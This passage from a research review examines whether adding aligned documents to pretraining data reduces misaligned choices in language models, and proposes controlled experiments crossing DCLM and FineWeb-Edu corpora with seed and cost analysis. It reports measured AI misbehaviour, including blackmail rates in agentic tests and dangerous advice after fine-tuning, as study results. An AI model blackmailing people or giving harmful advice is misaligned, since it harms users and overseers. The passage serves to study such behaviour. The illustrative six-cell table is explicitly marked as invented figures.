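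*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) studies a different technique and shows that these results can be fragile even within one family of models. The researchers used 300 million tokens of documents, and an equal amount of text the model had already seen, to teach NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super base model that harmful behaviour belongs to a special context, identified by an invented word. They then fine-tuned the model on dangerous medical, financial and sports advice with the invented word in the system prompt, and tested it without the word.

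The model gave risky advice in 21% of test cases, compared with 49% for a model given the same fine-tuning without the documents. On broader misalignment tests, the rates were 17% and 41%. The effect did not carry over reliably to models of 30 and 550 billion parameters in the same family, which O'Brien and colleagues attribute to sensitivity to the training settings. A plain instruction in the fine-tuning prompt to give harmful advice worked better than the documents at preventing risky advice later.

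### Too many differences at once

The table compares these studies with the DCLM experiment. None of them trained its starting model on DCLM or FineWeb-Edu alone, and none changed the pretraining mixture while keeping everything else the same.

| Study | Pretraining text | Parameters | Documents added | Later training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Mostly DCLM | 6.9 billion | 5.5 billion tokens throughout, or 500 million late | Chat fine-tuning and preference training | Large fall in misaligned choices, partly lost in post-training when documents came late |
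| OpenAI | OpenAI's own | About o4-mini's size | 340 million tokens after pretraining | Reasoning training without safety training | Small gaps on the original questions, no consistent gap on chat or agent tests |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Anthropic's own | Undisclosed | 14 million tokens of stories, or larger mixed sets | Chat fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning in some runs | Blackmail down from 65% to 19% |
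| Baines and colleagues | Those of Gemma and GLM models | 4 to 110 billion | 1 million to 1 billion tokens after pretraining | Chat fine-tuning, then task examples | Strong effect that a few conflicting examples reversed |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | Meta's, for Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 5 million tokens after post-training | Unrelated instruction data | Advantage gone after 5,000 samples |
| O'Brien and colleagues | NVIDIA's, for Nemotron 3 | 30 to 550 billion | 300 million tokens after pretraining | Chat fine-tuning, then harmful advice | Clear effect at 120 billion parameters only |

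OpenAI's experiment differs from the DCLM one in pretraining text, model size, when the documents were introduced, post-training and tests. A commercial mixture might weaken the documents' effect, perhaps because it contains so much more writing about AI, but OpenAI's weaker result doesn't establish this, since each of the other differences is known to change results by itself. In the charter experiments, documents that changed larger models had no effect on the 4-billion-parameter model. The DCLM study got very different misalignment rates from the same documents at different points in training, and Sam and colleagues found that introducing safety data earlier in pretraining also made a model's answers more helpful, though it slightly increased unnecessary refusals. Replacing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning removed most of the charter's effect.

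The evidence that the mixture itself matters is less direct. The toxicity experiments on C4 showed that the make-up of a corpus can change how well later training works, but they concerned abusive language in a billion-parameter model. For misaligned choices, the only direct comparison between baselines is between DCLM and its own topic-filtered version, and both had passed the same quality filter. The OpenAI result could therefore come entirely from the reasoning training, and the effect of the same documents might have faded just as quickly in a model pretrained on DCLM.

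## Experimental designs that isolate the baseline's effect

To find out whether the baseline corpus changes the effect of added documents, an experimenter has to change the corpus and keep the documents, model, training recipe and test the same. Nobody appears to have done this for dispositions with FineWeb-Edu and DCLM. The smallest design crosses the two corpora with three conditions: no added documents, neutral documents and aligned documents. Each of the six cells requires at least one model trained from scratch.

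### What the six cells show

The misalignment rates in this table are invented.

| Baseline | Nothing added | Neutral documents | Aligned documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 40% | 38% | 14% |
| DCLM | 46% | 34% | 10% |

The two models with no added documents differ by 6 points, which is the effect of the baseline alone. This difference could reflect how each corpus portrays AI, or only how well each model follows the scenarios. Comparing the neutral column with the others in the same row separates the effect of the generator's prose from the effect of what the AI does in the documents.

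The interaction term is the difference between the aligned documents' effects on the two baselines. With B₁ for FineWeb-Edu, B₂ for DCLM, D for the aligned documents and N for the neutral ones, it is

I = [m(B₁ + D) − m(B₁ + N)] − [m(B₂ + D) − m(B₂ + N)].

In the example, I = (14 − 38) − (10 − 34) = 0, because the documents lower the rate by 24 points on both baselines. An experimenter who skipped the neutral cells would get (14 − 40) − (10 − 46) = 10 and conclude that aligned documents work much better on DCLM. The 10-point difference comes entirely from the neutral text, which lowers the rate by 12 points on DCLM and 2 on FineWeb-Edu. Since the rate rarely has the same room to change on two baselines, the experimenter should also compute the interaction in log-odds.

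The published corpora differ in crawl dates and cleaning rules as well as in classifiers, so even a clear interaction between them wouldn't show which difference caused it. Wettig and colleagues avoided this problem by running both classifiers on one pool of pages. A disposition experiment could do the same and add a random sample of the pool as a third, lightly filtered baseline, which makes nine cells. For a run of 45 billion tokens that keeps a tenth of its pool, FineWeb-Edu's classifier would have to score 450 billion tokens, which would take about 180 H100 hours at the speed Penedo and colleagues reported. However, the results would describe the classifiers, not the corpora that earlier experiments used.

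### Checks before and during training

Before training, the experimenter should run the same topic filter over every baseline and count the writing about misbehaving AI separately from the rest. The two models with nothing added should be trained first, because they also serve as a pilot. If one scores too close to the floor or can't follow the scenarios, the experimenter can change the questions or the model size before training the models for the other four cells.

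The design needs at least two doses, because the 1% that Tice and colleagues used could push both baselines close to the floor and hide any interaction. A second dose of 0.1% would leave more room for an interaction to show. In a 45-billion-token run, the two doses are 450 million and 45 million tokens, well within the roughly 5.5 billion tokens of aligned documents that the team has published. Only the neutral documents would have to be generated, and 450 million tokens of them would cost about $225 at the team's generation rate. Each extra dose adds four cells to the design.

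Every cell should also train on the same number of tokens. Tice and colleagues added their documents without removing any DCLM text, which made those runs 1% longer. If the documents replace baseline text instead, the experimenter has to say which text. Dropping a random 1% of pages leaves the balance of genres unchanged. Dropping the lowest-scoring pages would also make the baseline cleaner, so the comparison would mix the effect of the cleaner baseline with the effect of the added documents.

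If a mixture also contains code or mathematics, only the web text should be displaced. In *Edu-QuRating*, Garrod, Ince and colleagues (2026) kept 10% mathematics and 20% Python code fixed in all their small models and varied only the other 70%. That portion was FineWeb-Edu in one model, more strictly filtered versions of FineWeb-Edu in two others, and half DCLM in a fourth.

Minder and colleagues used a stricter form of matching to compare documents seen early with documents seen late. They wrote short first-person reflections on the values at stake in selected pages and inserted them either throughout pretraining or only in its last stage. The model that received the reflections late was shown the selected pages a second time, but learned only from the reflections in that pass, so both models learned from exactly the same tokens.

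### Variation between seeds

A random seed fixes the chance elements of a training run, mainly the model's starting parameters and the order of its data. Tice and colleagues, who trained each model once, cite evidence that training is surprisingly stable across seeds. In the most detailed study of this, *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained ten models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, on the same English text and changed only the seed.

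Changing the seed barely affected average accuracy on standard tests, but it did change individual answers. By the end of training, agreement between seeds was about 0.5 as measured by Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two models agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. If two models each picked the misaligned action on 45% of two-option questions, they would agree on about 50% of questions by chance, and a κ of 0.5 would mean they agreed on about 75%. They would then give different answers to roughly 660 of the 2,671 article questions.

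If those 660 disagreements were independent, they would nearly cancel, and the two misalignment rates would typically differ by about one point. A difference of six points, or about 160 questions, would then be very unlikely to come from the seed. But a seed could shift a general tendency, such as a preference for the cautious-sounding option, which would move many answers in the same direction, and agreement scores can't rule this out.

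The study's measures of gender bias varied widely between seeds, which Van der Wal and colleagues attribute more to unreliable tests than to real differences in bias. A misalignment test resembles a bias test more than a science exam because it measures a preference, so stable exam scores are weak evidence that misalignment rates are also stable.

Two of the fifty runs were outliers. Both were among the ten runs at the largest model size, and both had sudden spikes in training loss. If 4% of runs go wrong this way, a design with six single runs has about a 22% chance of including at least one. At the largest size's rate of two in ten, the chance is about 74%. Experimenters can at least publish the loss curves, which would reveal such a run.

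Several capability studies suggest that average scores vary little between runs, while scores on individual tests vary more. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained models briefly on artificial bracket sequences before ordinary pretraining, using three seeds. The average gain was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, but the effect on one grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reran the last tenth of a DCLM model's training three times on different data and found a standard deviation of 0.1 points in the average score. Because the three runs shared the first 90% of their training, this figure excludes most of the variation a new seed would cause.

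Giving every cell the same starting parameters would remove little of the noise. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the loss of 300-million-parameter models had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the starting parameters changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both changed. Adding documents changes the data order, so that source of noise would remain.

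*ReScraper* (2026) is a well-replicated comparison of two cleaned web corpora, with five 400-million-parameter models trained on each. The average benchmark scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations of about 0.004, and the worst run on the better corpus beat the best run on the other. A single run on each corpus could have shown a gap of 0.003 instead of the 0.012 difference between the averages.

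No comparable figure for the misalignment rate seems to exist, so its standard deviation between runs, σ, has to be guessed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that rerunning the same fine-tuning recipe with different seeds produced roughly twice as much variation as the usual error from sampling test questions. With 2,671 questions and a rate of 45%, that sampling error is about one percentage point, so σ would be about two points if the ratio also holds for pretraining.

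With n runs per cell, the difference between two cells has a standard error of σ√(2/n). The interaction combines four cells, so its standard error is 2σ/√n, and measuring it with the same precision takes twice as many runs per cell. The table gives twice the standard error, which is roughly the smallest difference that chance is unlikely to produce.

| σ (points) | Two cells, one run each | Two cells, three runs each | Interaction, one run per cell | Interaction, three runs per cell |
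|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 3.3 | 8.0 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 11.3 | 6.5 | 16.0 | 9.2 |

The 6.1-point rise that Tice and colleagues found with misaligned documents throughout training is barely above the threshold if σ is two points and well below it if σ is four. The 35.5-point fall with aligned documents is far above the threshold at either σ. The interaction between DCLM and its topic-filtered version in their data, 35.5 − 26.7 = 8.8 points, is only just above its threshold at σ = 2. A design with one run per cell provides no estimate of σ, so readers can't tell which row of the table applies.

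### What the design costs

Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 H100 hours per model, and their figure of $35,000 is based on a price of $1.75 per hour. Garrod and colleagues' small models, with 1 billion parameters and 45 billion training tokens, took about 48 hours on eight H100s, or 384 GPU-hours. Minder and colleagues trained models between these two sizes, with 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, using about 6,300 GPU-hours each. The table applies the same hourly price to all three.

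| Model | Cost per run | Six cells, one seed | Six cells, three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 45 billion tokens | $670 | $4,000 | $12,000 |
| 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens | $11,000 | $66,000 | $198,000 |
| 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens | $35,000 | $210,000 | $630,000 |

A laboratory could train all six cells three times at the middle size with the compute needed to train each cell once at the largest size. That is probably the better choice, since an interaction from one run per cell would be hard to believe.

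These prices are probably too low now. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. At $2.35, the three-seed designs would cost about $16,000, $267,000 and $846,000. Published estimates also disagree about training efficiency. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) estimates that training a 4-billion-parameter model on 320 billion tokens costs about $26,000. Scaling that by parameters and tokens gives about $77,000 for the largest model in the table, more than twice what Tice and colleagues report.

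Using fewer seeds for pretraining than for later interventions saves money. *Exploring the benefits of alignment pretraining*, a funding proposal on Manifund, budgets two pretraining seeds and four seeds for each later intervention. It allows 1,700 Nvidia H200 GPU hours for two 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, and adds 15% to its totals for failed runs and tuning.

### What a small model may miss

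The design that needs the least compute might show no interaction because the model is too small. Minder and colleagues compared reflections present from the start of pretraining with reflections added only at the end. On a set of moral dilemmas in which one option was risky or deceptive, early insertion beat late insertion by about 4 points in a model of 1.7 billion parameters and by 19 points in a model of 3 billion. The larger model also trained on five times as much text, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of training length. Researchers who ran only the smaller scale would have seen little reason to prefer early insertion.

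Effects can also shrink as models grow. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (Kim, Chung et al., 2026) tested an older rule for selecting pages that resemble a benchmark. On FineWeb-Edu, the rule raised the average score by a point in a 1.34-billion-parameter model but not in a 3.33-billion-parameter one.

Models below a certain size can't do the test. All the models in the seed study, up to 410 million parameters, did no better than guessing on the harder reasoning benchmarks, and a small model could also do no better than guessing on the misalignment scenarios. Small models' results may also vary more between seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) found that larger models trained with different seeds became more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never did. A small-model design may therefore need more than three seeds,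 which would offset some of the compute it saves.

It is probably best to run the small design first, to learn how noisy the misalignment rate is and whether the questions work, and to treat a null interaction from it as unproven until the result is replicated in a larger model.

### Interventions run on both DCLM and FineWeb-Edu

Kim and colleagues have run one intervention on both corpora with several seeds, although they measured capabilities. They asked how much a model's score on a benchmark depends on whether its training corpus uses the benchmark's words. Their measure is the unigram cross-entropy,

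UCE(Q, P) = −Σ Q(w) log P(w),

where Q(w) is the frequency of word w in the benchmark and P(w) its frequency in the corpus. It is low when the corpus often uses the words that the benchmark uses.

The team ranked the documents in a corpus by how much each one lowers this number for seven commonsense and science tests, and kept the top 20%. They trained models on 70 billion tokens of the filtered text and compared them with models trained on random text from the same corpus, with three seeds per condition.

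The filter helped on both corpora, but more on DCLM. In models of 1.34 billion parameters, the average score on the seven tests rose from 59.1% to 61.9% on FineWeb-Edu, a gain of 2.7 points. On DCLM the gain was about 4.1 points in a comparison with matched seeds. The difference between the gains (the interaction) is about 1.4 points, and it is probably real, since standard deviations between seeds on these tests were about half a point or less. Part of it may come from test questions that appear in the training text, since removing the overlapping DCLM documents before filtering cut the DCLM gain to 3.4 points.

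The same filter changed the text less on DCLM than on FineWeb-Edu, but it changed the model more. On FineWeb-Edu, it lowered cross-entropy by 0.39 bits, and accuracy rose by about 8 points per bit. On DCLM, accuracy rose by 4.1 points, or about 14 points per bit, which implies that cross-entropy fell by only about 0.3 bits. Dispositions may not follow the same pattern, but this is good evidence that researchers shouldn't assume equal effects on the two corpora.

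Before training, researchers running disposition experiments could also compute the cross-entropy between each baseline and the misalignment questions, which takes little compute. If one corpus uses the vocabulary of the scenarios much more often, the model trained on it may understand the scenarios better, and part of the gap between the two controls would then come from vocabulary.

Garrod and colleagues changed the web text but didn't cross it with any other intervention. The average over nine tests was 38.1% with FineWeb-Edu, 39.6% with their strictest selection from it and 39.6% when DCLM replaced half of that selection. Each figure comes from a single run, and the published intervals cover only the choice of test questions. The team produced the strictest selection by accident, by sampling with the wrong thresholds, and it beat the planned version by 0.6 points, a gap that could easily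 be chance.

The nearest example for behaviour is an interaction between the pretraining mixture and later fine-tuning in an artificial setting. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained a small model on invented symbol-sequence tasks, each with two valid answers, one of which they arbitrarily labelled misaligned. After teaching the model the aligned answers, they fine-tuned it on misaligned answers to a single task in one setting. When pretraining had contained more misaligned answers, the effect of this fine-tuning spread further to other settings, but only for a task the model found hard.

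### Adding documents late to existing models

Most of the cost is pretraining, which experimenters can avoid by starting from existing open base models. Hugging Face and DCLM's developers have both published models trained on their corpora. Adding documents after midtraining, as Tice and colleagues did, takes only a billion extra tokens, or about 36 H100 hours ($64) at the average cost of their runs.

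Comparing existing models can't isolate the corpus's effect, because the models usually also differ in size, architecture and number of training tokens. Some have also been trained on multiple-choice questions and others haven't. If the documents work better on the DCLM model, any of these differences could be the reason.

Training one new model would remove most of these differences. The DCLM control of Tice and colleagues is public, so a laboratory could train a second model with the same recipe, replacing DCLM with FineWeb-Edu, for about $35,000. It could then add neutral or aligned documents late in both models' training, for a few hundred dollars per cell including post-training. The dose would have to be much smaller than the 500 million tokens Tice and colleagues added late, to avoid a floor effect in both models.

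Late insertion can't show how the baseline interacts with documents spread through pretraining. Minder and colleagues found that the model did better than the control on the dilemmas when reflections were added from the start, but not when they were added only at the end. The baseline might change the effect of early documents but not late ones, or the reverse.

Repeating the late stage with new seeds takes little compute, but it measures only the noise from that stage. The FineWeb-Edu twin and the DCLM control would each still come from a single pretraining run, so late-stage repeats cannot separate the effect of the corpus from random variation between those two runs.
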